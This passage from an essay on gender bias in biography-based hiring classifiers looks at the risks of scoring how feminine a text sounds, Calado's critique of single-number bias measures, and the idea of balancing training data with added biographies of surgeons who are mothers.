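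This reply does not cover a style that the employer dislikes in everyone. A better reply in that case is that the woman often did not choose the style. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia articles about notable women say more about romantic and family life than articles about men do, and the subjects rarely write those articles. A woman who writes her own biography may have no safe option, because she may have to sound masculine for a classifier that scores masculine writing higher and feminine for an interviewer who, like Hopkins's colleagues, dislikes bluntness in women.

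Some style preferences are legitimate. An employer hiring an editor can reject a badly written biography, provided that "badly written" does not just mean that it sounds as if a woman wrote it.

### Does scoring femininity entrench stereotypes?

Detecting these penalties requires identifying gendered language, which has its own risks. A tool that labels family as feminine and computers as masculine repeats the stereotypes its users want to remove. If a company stores femininity scores, a recruiter could use them to screen people. A low score could also draw unwanted attention to a transgender woman whose biography reflects earlier stages of her career.

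Refusing to measure gendered language would leave the stereotypes in place and make them harder to see. At Hopkins's trial, the social psychologist Susan Fiske identified signs of stereotyping in the partners' written comments, but admitted that she could not say with certainty whether any particular comment resulted from stereotyping. Similarly, a norm scorer can reveal a pattern across many biographies but is a poor basis for a conclusion about one person.

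Whether it is acceptable to score how feminine a text sounds therefore depends heavily on the purpose. It seems defensible for an audit that reports only the overall results and deletes the individual scores, but not for showing recruiters how feminine each applicant sounds.

### Calado's objection to measuring bias as one quantity

Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, draws on queer studies to criticise how researchers measure gender bias in language. The first "myth" is that bias is categorical, so a test only has to establish whether it is present. The second is that bias is zero-sum, so the remedy is to make masculine and feminine words symmetrical.

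Calado distinguishes denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation, which a single score can fail to separate. Associating femininity with motherhood does not necessarily demean women. "Delicate" can suggest subtlety or weakness, and the harm begins when people use the second meaning to treat women as needing protection or control. Masculine and feminine words are also often not equivalent. "Spinster" is an insult in a way that "bachelor" is not, so replacing "bachelor" with "spinster" adds an insult as well as changing the gender.

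Calado mostly discusses tests of word embeddings. Cheng and colleagues' correlation among women, $r_c$, avoids some of the criticism because it does not compare women with men and varies in strength. But Calado's first objection is not really about a lack of degrees, since the main target, the Word Embedding Association Test, already produces a number. That makes "categorical" a slightly odd description. The more convincing complaint is that the strength of an association does not show what kind it is or whether it does harm.

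The same complaint applies to $r_c$. A value of −0.3 could come from "mother", which may be unfair to use, or from words like "computer", which may be fair. Restricting the scorer to occupation-irrelevant words helps, but someone still has to judge whether using the remaining words is fair.

Calado's second objection applies almost literally to the norm scorer's single scale. Separate scales for masculinity and femininity would avoid this problem, but they would still not distinguish harmless associations from harmful ones.

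Calado does not want researchers to eliminate gendered language and points to "bias amplification" instead. This method adds training examples that combine a feminine trait with an occupation people associate with men, such as "the pretty doctor". For the surgeon classifier, this could mean adding biographies of surgeons who mention being mothers. If 8 of 80 female surgeons do so (10%), adding 10 more such biographies would raise the share to 18 of 90 (20%). If 20% of female nurses also mention being mothers, that detail would no longer help to tell female surgeons from female nurses.

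This would keep motherhood in the biographies and remove one reason to penalise it. It would not deal with words that nobody thought to balance. If the extra biographies are invented, they may also teach the classifier somebody's idea of how mothers write.
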